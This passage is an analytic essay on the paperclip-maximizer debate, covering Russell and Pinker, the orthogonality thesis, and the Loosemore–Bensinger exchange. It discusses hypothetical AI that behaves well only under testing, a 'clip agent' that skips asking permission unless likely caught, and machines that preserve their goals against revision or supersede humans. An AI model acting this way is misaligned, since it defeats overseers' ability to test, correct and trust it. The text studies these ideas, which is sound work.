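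Pinker finished by using Russell's own words against him. Russell had once told an interviewer that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because people just call it building bridges. In the same way, Pinker said, an AI that avoids such idiocies is just AI. He argued that it doesn't need extra safeguards, because avoiding such idiocies is part of intelligence.

The analogy works better for Russell than for Pinker. Bridges stay up because engineers have long studied how they fail. "Bridge-building" now includes that knowledge, but a town that had never built a bridge would not gain it by using the word. Russell's line makes sense as a demand that AI researchers treat safety as part of the job, but Pinker used it to claim that they already do.

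Pinker said that if a tiny probability of extinction were enough to justify concern, we would also have to worry about the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell replied by asking whether Pinker wouldn't want to discuss them if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. He then said that Bostrom had offered the paperclip machine as a thought experiment about how badly we judge the consequences of goals that seem innocuous, not as one of the likelier ways for humanity to end.

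Russell then proposed that they stop using the word "intelligent". He thought Pinker was using it to mean that a system always behaves as we wish it would. Under that definition there is no problem to discuss, but nobody knows how to build such a system. Engineers did know how to build an optimizer with a fixed objective, according to Russell, who called this approach the "standard model" of AI.

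Pinker's next answer shows that the charge was largely fair. He agreed that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace, but said that such a machine would be self-evidently unintelligent. Russell's argument needed only the claim that it would be a menace. Pinker also made two points that the charge doesn't address. He said that nobody was funding super-optimizers told to cure cancer and given the power to kidnap people, which is a claim about what engineers do. He also denied that he was attacking straw men, because the example of an AI that gives people tumours came from Russell's own book.

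Russell then granted that we have several goals, and said that a field called multi-attribute utility theory had been studying how to combine them for more than fifty years. Uber's software already balances several goals when it sends a car to the airport. But goals that a system weighs against one another amount to a single ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether that ranking agrees with ours. Someone who listed a thousand things that people value might leave out another million. Russell's example was the colour of the sky, which is on nobody's list of human values because nobody is proposing to change it. Many people would still be very upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. He said that an optimizer will typically push the things missing from its list to extreme values, because this lets it score better on the things that are listed.

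### A hundred hectares

A small invented example shows how this happens. A community has 100 hectares of land. It gives *x* hectares to paperclip factories and keeps the rest as farmland. The clips are worth 10*x*, and the energy to make them costs 2*x*. The farmland is worth 80 times the square root of its area, so the first few hectares matter a great deal and each further one matters less. The true value of any division of the land is therefore:

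V(x) = 10x − 2x + 80√(100 − x)

An optimizer that counts only clips maximizes 10*x*, where *x* is the number of hectares used to make them, so it chooses *x* = 100 and leaves no farmland. Suppose the designers take Pinker's advice and give it a second goal of saving energy. It now maximizes 10*x* − 2*x*, or 8*x*, which also rises with every hectare, so it again chooses 100.

| Hectares of factories | Clips minus energy | Farmland | True value |
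|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 50 | 400 | 566 | 966 |
| 75 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 99 | 792 | 80 | 872 |
| 100 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

The best choice is 75 hectares of factories. Up to that point, each additional hectare adds more value than the farmland it replaces, and beyond it, less. The optimizer builds 100 because it doesn't count the farmland. The last hectare raises its score by 8 and destroys farmland worth 80 to the community. By then the true value is back to 800, the same as with no factories. The second goal made no difference because the designers had still left out the farmland.

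So Russell was right that the number of goals doesn't settle the matter. But the same example also supports Pinker in part, because it shows that even a clumsy allowance for a problem can remove most of the harm if the designers have thought of the problem. Suppose the designers remember the farmland but have the optimizer count it at half its real worth. The optimizer then keeps 6.25 hectares of farmland, and the true value is 950. Or suppose they put no value on farmland and simply forbid the optimizer to use more than 80 hectares. The true value is then about 998. The brakes on a car are a safeguard of this second kind.

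The many-goals version therefore gives some reassurance about the dangers designers foresee, but none about those they don't. The harm from an omission also depends on whether the missing item competes with something on the list, as farms compete with factories for land, and on how much the system can change the world. Car designers, for example, don't have to mention the colour of the sky, because no car can change it.

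### Would testing reveal the omission?

Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, but said the scare stories all involve a single goal. Russell said these stories are replies to people who think there is an easy solution. Someone proposes an objective, such as making everyone happy, and someone else finds a way of achieving it that nobody would want. Pinker doubted that AI researchers needed a warning against anything so absurd, and said that of course we should "test the living daylights" out of any system before we let it control anything.

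This is a strong reply to the farmland example. Anyone who ran the optimizer on a simulated 100 hectares would see that no farms were left and change the objective, even if they had not thought of farmland in advance. They would notice a world made of paperclips at least as easily.

Russell replied by inviting Pinker to write out the correct objective in his next paper, so that people like Bostrom could look for the flaw. He thought it optimistic to expect testing to work on something much more powerful than we are. Testing often fails even for ordinary products. He said Intel had tested its Pentium chip with billions of multiplications and still missed a bug in the circuit. (The famous Pentium bug was in division, but this doesn't affect his argument.) Testers can check a multiplication against the right answer, but to test an AI that acts in the world, they would have to simulate the world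 and all the ways the system might use it.

Tests can also mislead careful testers. Suppose the community first lets the optimizer decide how to use only 10 of its 100 hectares. The optimizer builds factories on all 10, and the true value rises from 800 to about 839. With control of 50 hectares, it raises the value to 966. The community ends up better off than before in every trial up to 75 hectares, so testers would find an improvement even if they measured everything they care about. The optimizer always builds on all the land it controls, but this becomes harmful only when it controls more than 75 hectares.

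An attentive tester might notice this pattern in time, or see the gains shrinking. The community could also extend the optimizer's control a few hectares at a time and take some back when things got worse. Careful engineers work in roughly this way, and it is a good approach for systems that people can still correct. It also requires the system to behave the same way in trials as it will afterwards. The farmland optimizer meets this condition because it does not detect that it is being tested. But the comprehension version assumes a machine that understands people very well, which could probably work out what its testers hoped to see. The better it understands them, the less they can conclude from its good behaviour in a test, unless they already know that it cares about what they want.

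Pinker gave Russell a different answer. He said that whatever makes it hard to predict an AI's failures would also make it hard for the AI to be superintelligent. It could not foresee how people would react to it, and it would have to learn about the physical world through experiments, which take time. This is a reason to doubt stories in which an AI's elaborate plan works perfectly the first time. But a machine can do harm that its testers failed to predict without having perfect foresight, as in the example of the optimizer that takes the last hectare. Pinker added that such a system would be likely to make stupid errors, which was a reason not to give it power. This argument for caution assumes that the machine would be stupid, although he had begun by saying that an intelligent machine would not be so stupid.

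Russell and Pinker disagreed less than they seemed to. Russell said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us. He expected early warnings, after which people would either solve the problem or restrict further development. He also admitted that he did not know how to stop the kind of machine he favours, one that is uncertain what people want, from changing people's preferences to suit itself. Anything such a machine does will affect those preferences to some degree. But he did not accept that engineers could avoid a failure without first describing it. He compared his work to asking what would happen in a nuclear plant if the molten sodium in the pipes met the water on the turbine side. Pinker thought that questions about enslaving humanity for cancer experiments were too remote to help anyone build a safe machine, and that clever people should be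 thinking about climate change.

### Who would build such a thing?

Near the end of the conversation, Russell described a Facebook exchange with Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist. By Russell's account, LeCun wrote that there was no real risk, because only someone very foolish would give a powerful system an incorrect objective and release it all over the world. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximizing clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when asked why, said it was the incorrect objective.

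If Russell reported the exchange accurately, it is a good answer to the claim that competent engineers don't make this mistake. They made it on a global scale, presumably after plenty of testing. But the company also noticed the mistake and changed the objective, as LeCun expects engineers to do, and the software had no way to resist. The story shows that the design version overestimates how reliably people avoid bad objectives, but it doesn't show whether they could still correct one in a much more capable system.

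Russell gave another example, taken from the inventor Danny Hillis, who suggested treating the fossil fuel industry as if it were an AI. The industry maximizes something like its profits, ignores the damage, and has so far outwitted everyone who tried to stop it. Pinker preferred the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the harm that fossil fuels do. His explanation doesn't really conflict with Russell's. Like the farmland, a cost that nobody has to pay can be left out of the industry's calculations. In this case people noticed the omission long ago and still didn't correct it.

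In his interview with The Hub, LeCun put more weight on what engineers will do in future. He said that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone has invented it is like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. He argued that superintelligence will not just emerge one day. People will have to build it, starting with much less intelligent systems that they can switch off, and he said they won't build it if they can't make it safe. As an example, he mentioned nuclear-powered cars, which people seriously considered in the 1950s but gave up as too dangerous.

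This version of the objection predicts that people will do difficult work and stop if it fails, and it doesn't depend on what the machine would understand. The turbojet comparison supports the first part, since LeCun said that enormous resources went into making jet engines safe. The second part is harder to accept, partly because he also called chatbots like ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" in the interview. He didn't believe that making them larger would bring them to human-level intelligence, and he bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. He said he had a possible solution, but nobody had built it yet. Millions of people were already using the chatbots, so companies evidently release systems that LeCun considers unsafe in principle, as long as they think the systems are too weak to do much harm. His prediction requires companies to recognize when a system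 is no longer that weak.

Pinker told Fridman that the code of engineering is to test a system before putting it in charge of something like a power station, and that he would start to worry if that culture changed radically. He saw no sign of this, though he accepted that some engineers might be irresponsible and said the law should hold them to account. Fridman, who was working on self-driving cars, said he found it a little offensive to suggest that engineers would forget about safety.

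The physicist Max Tegmark, who argued against LeCun in the Toronto debate, thought the culture had already changed. He told The Hub that researchers had long advised against connecting powerful AI systems to the internet, teaching them to write code or teaching them to manipulate people. In his view, companies had abandoned all three precautions under commercial pressure by 2023. Pinker could answer that a chatbot with an internet connection isn't in charge of a power station. But if companies drop precautions whenever a product seems too weak to need them, the design version of the objection holds only as long as they judge the product's strength correctly.

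## The orthogonality reply: intelligence does not settle goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. Bostrom (2012) stated it under that name in *The Superintelligent Will*. It is the usual reply to the many sceptics who suspect that a machine clever enough to take over the world ought to be clever enough to see that paperclips don't matter. If intelligence did bring good goals with it, people would depend less on careful engineers. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, at right angles (orthogonal) to each other, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. One brilliant machine could have the goal of curing cancer, and an equally brilliant one could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

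Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he thinks people underestimate the range of possible minds because they have met so few kinds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, though their brains were nearly identical. Even an intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young, whereas an AI need not care about any of them.

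### Means and ends

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His broader 2003 definition of superintelligence included general wisdom, which gave critics an opportunity to object.

The narrow definition supports the thesis because getting better at finding means to an end doesn't in itself change the end. Suppose a program has one part that predicts the outcome of each plan and another that scores those outcomes. A programmer could replace "count the paperclips" with "count the hospital beds" in the scoring part without changing the predicting part, so the program would be just as intelligent as before.

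*Orthogonality thesis*, an article on the LessWrong forum, supports this with a comparison. Suppose aliens offered a superintelligent version of you an enormous payment to do something odd, such as make a great many paperclips. You would presumably find very good ways to do it. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to find the same ways, since the facts about steel and electricity don't depend on why anyone wants to know them.

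The article also describes how the orthogonality thesis could be false. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if some defect kept it from noticing that they are pointless, and that defect might make it worse at thinking in general. The paid agent, which knows that paperclips are pointless and wants the money, would not have the defect. Anyone who rejects the thesis needs to explain why a machine with a pointless final goal would also be worse at practical work such as metallurgy.

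Russell, talking to Pinker on the Future of Life Institute podcast, traced the idea behind the thesis to Aristotle, who said that we deliberate about means and not about ends, so that a doctor does not choose whether to heal. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Believing that it is raining sends you back for an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine that learned everything about human values would not act on that knowledge unless it already wanted something to which the knowledge was relevant. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* presents Bostrom's thesis as similar to Hume's but narrower, with "intelligence" and "final goals" in place of the more loaded "reason" and "morality".

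Philosophers still dispute Hume's theory, and Bostrom avoids relying on it. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, a machine might have another desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. Its workings might even be so unlike ours that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than have a mild headache on Wednesday, though when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but he points out that the man may be superb at planning. The man could compare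 surgeons, negotiate the price and book an operation without anaesthetic for a future Tuesday.

### What is possible and what is likely

The orthogonality reply is only about whether a superintelligent paperclip machine is possible. One can accept that it is and still deny that it is likely, or that the methods companies use to train AI would produce one. Similarly, the French writer Georges Perec wrote a whole novel without the letter "e", so such novels are possible, but nobody should expect the next novel they pick up to be like that. Whether a writing course produces authors who avoid the letter depends on what it teaches.

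Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis implies most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, but not that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects people. Elsewhere in the paper, he claims that a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. That may be true of a machine whose programmers write down its goal, but it is a separate engineering claim that needs its own evidence.

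Nick Bostrom suggests three ways to predict what a particular machine would do without inferring its goals from its intelligence. If its designers are competent, it will probably pursue the goal they chose. If they made it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. If nobody knows its final goal, one can still ask which instrumental goals would serve almost any final goal.

A commenter on *General purpose intelligence*, another LessWrong article, thought even the claim about possibility was too strong. If a goal is a ranking of all the ways the world could be, there are uncountably many goals, and any language can express only a vanishing fraction of them. The commenter suggested a more modest "upscalability" thesis: if an agent with some goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal. This is enough for the paperclip story, because a fairly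 stupid machine that pursues paperclips is easy to imagine, and the sceptic would have to say at what level of intelligence such a machine becomes impossible.

### Can Pinker have it both ways?

Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis can agree with sceptics like Mitchell to call a machine "intelligent" only if it has common sense and decent goals. The intelligence axis on Bostrom's graph would then need a new label, perhaps "skill at achieving its goals", but the machines' positions on the graph would not change. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean this skill alone because he wanted to work out what different systems would do.

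Pinker accepts the orthogonality thesis. He told Russell that what you want and how to get it are logically independent questions. He quoted Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions, and called "orthogonality thesis" a "fancy-schmancy" term for Hume's distinction.

He used the distinction to argue that an AI would have no reason to want to dominate us. Intelligence and dominance go together in humans, he said, because natural selection is a competition, but an artefact need not have the same goals as a product of natural selection. He also denied that every complex system must work to preserve itself. His examples were the honeybee, which dies when it stings because evolution has shaped it to protect the colony, and his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet.

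The phone is a weak example because it makes no plans, but the general point is sound. It also means that intelligence doesn't bring kindness or concern about side effects, just as it doesn't bring a wish to dominate. A machine needs intelligence to predict that its factory will poison a river, but its goals determine whether it tries to avoid this. Pinker had already agreed that intelligence does not imply any particular goals, "at least not by definition", so he could not consistently go on to call a super-optimizer with a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent".

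He might answer that intelligence requires a mind to have several goals, even if Hume left open which ones. But he gave no reason why a machine with one goal would be worse at planning, and Russell had pointed out that several goals, once weighed against each other, amount to a single ranking.

Pinker can accept Hume's distinction and still say that no sensible engineer would build such a machine, because that is a prediction about engineers. Most of what is persuasive in his attack on the paperclip story can be restated as this prediction, but it is then no longer an argument about what intelligence is.

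Pinker also described a way to get from reasoning to morality. People who want to persuade others can't insist that only their own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you", so they have to grant others whatever they demand for themselves. Pinker said this applies as soon as we care about persuading others or depend on how they treat us. An AI that had to bargain with equals might meet that condition, but one that could safely ignore people would not. An AI that needed people's help for a few years could argue impartially during that time without believing what it said.

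### A mind that reflects on its goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a more careful objection in 2021. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, quotes their version of the argument they were attacking:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

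Müller and Cannon thought that the argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI changes the meaning of "intelligence" between its premises. A machine that escapes human control has general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. Bostrom's thesis, they argued, holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason about how to achieve a given goal. People can also think about ethics and ask whether their goals are worth having. A machine with general intelligence could do this too, so it would realize that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips is wrong and change its goal.

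They asked how the machine could fail to revise its goals and act on the new ones. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might also reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but fail to act on the changes.

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. He dismisses the idea that it would revise its goals and then ignore them, since a machine's goal, as AI researchers use the word, is whatever it acts to achieve. It is harder to say whether it would choose to reflect on its final goal, though it would certainly think about its instrumental goals, as any good planner does. Humans seem to question their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest that a cleverer mind would do so even more. Häggström calls this a wild extrapolation and suspects that the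 answer depends on the machine's design.

He relies on Bostrom's reason for expecting a machine to keep its goal rather than revise it. If something prompts the paperclip machine to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be better, it still measures "better" in paperclips, so it will nearly always return to making them, however long it reflects.

There are exceptions, in which an agent's existing goal gives it a reason to adopt a new one. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that cares about ecosystems captures the paperclip machine and reads its code. It threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the machine rewrites its own goal. If the machine agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The machine works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it changes its goal to conservation.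 Häggström notes that this depends on how the machine makes decisions, since under some theories of rational choice it should refuse to give in to blackmail. Bostrom has a gentler example, in which an agent adopts keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will make deals with it.

Müller and Cannon also imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose that such a machine might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. Müller and Cannon asked why it would never occur to the machine that killing all humans has negative utility, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. It seemed arbitrary to them that the machine could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

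Häggström answers that the machine can think about all these propositions but may not accept all of them. Greater intelligence, for example, makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, killing all humans has no negative utility as long as the number of wins stays the same, and a clever machine will see this. If it instead means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine may agree that killing everyone has negative utility and carry on anyway, because its goal is to win at Go.

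This answer works well for a machine that has one definite final goal and knows what it is, but less well for people. Bostrom mentions people who don't particularly like children but decide to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Russell told Pinker that such changes were a real philosophical puzzle, since someone whose objectives change can expect to fail at the old ones. Häggström's explanation is that people don't clearly know their own final goals, if they have any, so they try out different ones and are easily influenced. He regards this as confusion, not a sign of greater intelligence. He may be right, but he hasn't shown that a superintelligence would be free of it. A machine as muddled as we are might well drift away from paperclips, or equally from whatever good goals it started with.

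Häggström admits to some circular reasoning. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow interest in paperclips. He replied that if it did, its goal could never have been simply to maximize paperclips. It must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of making paperclips and nothing else, which is what Lindenfors was questioning.

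### If there are moral truths

The paperclip maximizer judges every goal by how many paperclips pursuing it would produce. A moral realist thinks there is another standard that holds regardless of what anyone wants, and may expect a wise enough mind to discover it and live by it.

According to Häggström, this expectation is correct only if there is an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that knows it is compelled to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and concedes that, if it holds, most of his reasoning about the paperclip machine fails.

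Bostrom is less willing to concede this. He says that even if nobody could fully understand the moral facts without acting on them, a machine might be superb at finding means to ends but lack whatever faculty full moral understanding requires. Müller and Cannon could reply that such a machine would not have general intelligence. They would be right by definition, and that would be a problem for anyone who insists that the dangerous machine must surpass us at everything. But the machine could build factories or defeat its opponents without moral understanding, unless such abilities somehow depend on it.

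A machine that followed the true morality might not spare us either. Suppose pleasure is the only good and we ought to produce as much of it as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a morally perfect superintelligence might replace us with something that yields more of it per kilogram. Häggström recalls that Bostrom discussed this case in his 2014 book and proposed a compromise in which the machine would use nearly all of the accessible universe for pleasure but leave us the Milky Way. So a moral realist who wants to reassure people about AI must also claim that morality favours keeping humans alive. Most realists probably believe this, but the Tall Order doesn't guarantee it.

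Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true, but thinks it should still have some probability, *q*. If *r* is the risk of catastrophe when it is false and *s* is the risk when it is true, then:

overall risk = (1 − q) × r + q × s

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all three parts of moral realism are true, and that the risk is zero if they are and 10 per cent if they aren't. The overall risk is then 8 per cent. Moral realism offers much comfort only to people who are nearly certain of all three parts.

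Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that a machine which revises its goals might settle on one of a limited number of stable goals, some much better for people than others. This lies between the orthogonality thesis, under which the machine could settle on almost any goal, and the Tall Order, under which it could settle on only one. Developers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's goals than Bostrom supposes, and would need to start it close enough to a good stable goal that it settles there.

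### Knowledge and values that evolved together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen objects to the graph itself, because he thinks intelligence and values are not separate dimensions in real minds. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can harm it. The taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it would cause illness. Eyes pick out dangers and opportunities and ignore most of the rest, rather than recording a neutral picture for another part of the brain to evaluate. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive.

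Heylighen argues that any real intelligence needs values to tell it what is relevant, because it cannot examine every possibility. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no computer could examine them all, and the real world has far more possibilities than a chessboard. He thinks a machine that judged everything by its effect on the number of paperclips would be unable to sort through these possibilities. It could not even list the obstacles to its plan, which would include termites, rust, meteorites and nesting birds.

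Go is a useful test of this argument. Russell said that a player has a couple of hundred legal moves at any time and that a game lasts a couple of hundred moves, which makes about 200^200, or 10^460, sequences. Machines whose only goal is to win now play far better than humans, because they have learned which positions look promising and don't have to examine every sequence. Heylighen is right that a mind needs something like values to direct its attention, but those values only have to suit its own final goal. A paperclip machine would have to treat steel as worth its attention, but could do so without valuing people.

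Heylighen could answer that Go is a closed world with fixed rules. He accepts that more computing power helps a great deal with such problems, but says it helps much less with societies, markets and the weather. Russell also called the difference between the Go board and the real world dramatic. Nobody has built a machine that pursues one goal with superhuman skill across ordinary life, and perhaps nobody will. But the list of obstacles doesn't show that such a machine is impossible. Businesses don't remove every obstacle to their plans either, and Bostrom's machine would only have to manage better than the people trying to stop it.

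One of Heylighen's arguments relies on the separation of intelligence and goals that he rejects. He says that an AI's human-like reasoning does not in the least imply a human-like desire for power, because such desires come from natural selection. This is also Pinker's argument about dominance, and it works only if an AI can reason without having the motives that accompany reasoning in humans. Heylighen's strongest claim is narrower and concerns large language models, which learn their knowledge and their values from the same human texts. If he is right, such training is unlikely to produce a paperclip maximizer, even though one is possible.

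### "It's boring"

The pseudonymous guest Lumpenspace, who wants more intelligence to exist in the world, attacked the thesis in a live debate on the podcast Doom Debates in 2026, *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. He told the host, Liron Shapira, that no intelligence able to overcome humans would fill the universe with paperclips, because "it's boring". Shapira asked him to imagine a "goal engine", a program that can plan a way to achieve anything. He then asked when the program, if told to pursue paperclips, would stop and complain of boredom, given that he hadn't programmed any boredom into it.

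Lumpenspace replied that such a program would never exist. He thought Shapira was imagining a creature with godlike powers and the goals of an insect. He argued that goals become more varied and easier to change as intelligence increases, from a thermostat to simple animals, a crow and a person. He couldn't imagine the mathematician John von Neumann wanting to be the best in the world at sudoku. As a counterexample, Shapira offered the sushi chef from the film *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, who seems very intelligent and just wants to make perfect sushi.

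Neither example proves much. Everything in Lumpenspace's list except the thermostat evolved, so, like Arendt and Hill, these cases all come from a small region of Bostrom's graph. They may show that natural selection tends to produce clever animals with complicated goals, but someone designing a machine doesn't have to follow that pattern.

Later in the debate, Lumpenspace conceded that a machine could pursue something uninteresting, but said that agents that wanted intelligence would out-compete it. Shapira answered that a paperclip machine would want intelligence too, as a means to more paperclips. Lumpenspace then argued that self-improvement would change the machine's goals. He said evolution has often turned means into ends, as when people have sex for pleasure and use condoms.

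Rejecting the orthogonality thesis doesn't necessarily lead to a safer future. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example as a warning, and it suits them better, because if self-improvement changes a machine's goals, a machine that starts out caring about people may stop. Lumpenspace didn't claim otherwise. When Shapira suggested that, on his view, intelligence bends towards morality, Lumpenspace said no several times. He put the chance that no biological humans will exist at perhaps 30 per cent, probably within a couple of generations, and he was content for something more intelligent to supersede us, even if what it did would look horrible to us.

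By the end, the two men were arguing about which kinds of machine would win a competition, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't address. Bostrom's graph has room for both Shapira's paperclip machine and a superintelligence whose final goal is to do what people meant. As long as both are possible, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will be safe, which undercuts the sceptics who argued from the word "intelligent". But the graph doesn't show that the machine will be dangerous either. Patel's objection to Yudkowsky's talk of staples and spirals also applies here, since developers don't pick a system's goals at random from all the possible ones.

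## Knowing what was meant and caring about it

A machine can understand what people want without having a motive to bring it about. This is a reply to sceptics who accept that intelligence doesn't settle a machine's goals, but who still find the paperclip story silly because the machine will understand the people who built it. A swindler has to understand what his victim hopes for and would never agree to, and he uses that understanding to take more of the victim's money.

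### Two agents with the same beliefs

Suppose two agents are each considering a plan for a factory. Both think that, if asked, people would be 60 per cent likely to approve the plan and 40 per cent likely to veto it. Each can go ahead without asking, or ask first and obey the answer.

One of them, the clip agent, values only paperclips, and the plan would make 100. Going ahead is worth 100 to it and asking is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, so it goes ahead. The other, the assistant, values what people want. It counts the plan as +10 if they approve of it and −20 if they don't. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a vetoed plan counts as 0, so the assistant asks.

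| | Goes ahead | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Clip agent | 100 | 60 |
| Assistant | −2 | 6 |

The two agents know the same things about people, and learning more would not make them act alike. If both found out that people would certainly veto the plan, the assistant would drop it. The clip agent would still get 100 clips by going ahead but would now get none by asking, so it would have more reason than before not to ask.

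The clip agent can also behave well for its own reasons. If people would catch it and scrap the clips half the time, going ahead would be worth only 50, so it would ask, as the assistant does. An observer would see both agents ask until the chance of getting caught fell below 40 per cent.

So the "dumb superintelligence" objection is right about the assistant and wrong about the clip agent. The example stipulates what each one values, so it doesn't show which of them developers are more likely to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similarly modest claim about morality, that even if a superintelligence recognized the right values, we could not be sure it would act on them.

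### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Richard Loosemore, who named the fallacy of dumb superintelligence in a 2012 essay, thought that stories about such machines contradicted themselves. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he attacked the story of a machine that has the goal of maximizing human happiness and puts everybody on a dopamine drip. He quoted Luke Muehlhauser's version from a MIRI FAQ, in which the machine finds it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore asked how a machine could be clever enough to be unstoppable and yet believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He said most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the jars.

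Loosemore thought the storytellers were assuming what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine with this doctrine cannot consider that its reasoning might have gone wrong, even when it meets evidence that its conclusion is unsound. But a superintelligence would know many ways for its reasoning to go wrong. Its abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut its searches short, so its answer may depend on where it stopped. It would therefore know that it was fallible while acting as though it weren't, and Loosemore didn't believe that any coherent, intelligent system could tolerate that contradiction.

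Loosemore imagined the programmers confronting the nanny. They point out that its reasoning can go wrong, and that a plan so contrary to their intentions is a perfect example. In his view, the story makes sense only if the nanny replies, "I don't care."

Rob Bensinger had already defended that reply in 2013, in an essay answering Loosemore's original one. Bensinger imagined someone who wishes for his values to be fulfilled and finds himself in a heap of ashes. The genie was a superintelligence, so it understood the wish. It was also powerful enough to grant it, and nobody had made it hateful. The remaining possibility is that the genie "knows, but doesn't care". Bensinger said that a superintelligence would have an accurate map of the world, including what people value, but that its own goals need not be tied to that part of the map. The genie could predict exactly how much its programmers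 would regret their code without changing its behavior.

Loosemore complained that Bensinger had answered an argument he never made, namely that a machine too dumb to understand "be friendly" would be too dumb to be dangerous. His actual objection was that the machine in these stories is inconsistent. It understands people well enough to outwit them when they try to unplug it, yet when it thinks about happiness, it can't see that people should have some say, or that they might not want as much happiness as possible. He wanted to know why anyone expected it to fail this test "like a village idiot" and pass all the others.

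Loosemore put the case more precisely in the discussion that followed. In his example, a machine tells people that its goal is a certain class of results, X, and they are satisfied with its description of X. One day its goal code recommends an action that violates every part of that description. Loosemore thought that the code would obviously include a check for such inconsistencies, and that the machine would want to carry out the check as much as anything else because it was part of the goal. Another participant replied that the machine's goal must have been something else, Z, from the beginning, and that the action might be consistent with Z. Loosemore said that this changed the story, because Muehlhauser's machine was sincerely trying to make people happy. The other participant answered that the hard part was getting a machine to sincerely have the goal X.

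The two sides were arguing about different nannies. Suppose a nanny's goal is to raise the level of dopamine in human brains. When people protest that they hate the drip, it believes them, but their protests give it no information about dopamine levels. It can be as humble about its reasoning as Loosemore could wish, and check the dose and recalibrate its sensors every morning. "Happiness" was only the programmers' name for the quantity they told it to increase. The nanny doesn't claim that people are happy in their own sense of the word, so its beliefs don't contradict each other.

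Now suppose a nanny's goal is to make people happy in whatever sense they mean. The protests are then evidence about whether it is succeeding. A nanny that ignored the protests would be making a mistake by its own standard, and Loosemore could fairly ask how a machine that handles this evidence so badly can handle other evidence well. Bensinger's phrase doesn't fit this nanny, which cares about what people meant but is bad at working it out.

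Bensinger's reply shows that the dopamine machine is a coherent idea. Loosemore's argument is still a useful check on people who tell the story, because they can easily start with a machine that sincerely wants people to be happy and end with one that wants dopamine. Muehlhauser did something like this when he described a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that puts people in jars, since it is hard to see why a machine that really had those motivations would do that.

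Loosemore went further and predicted that even a badly designed machine would notice the contradiction and repair itself. But the dopamine machine would find nothing to repair, because it would judge any proposed change to its goal by the goal it already had, as Häggström argued about paperclip maximizers.

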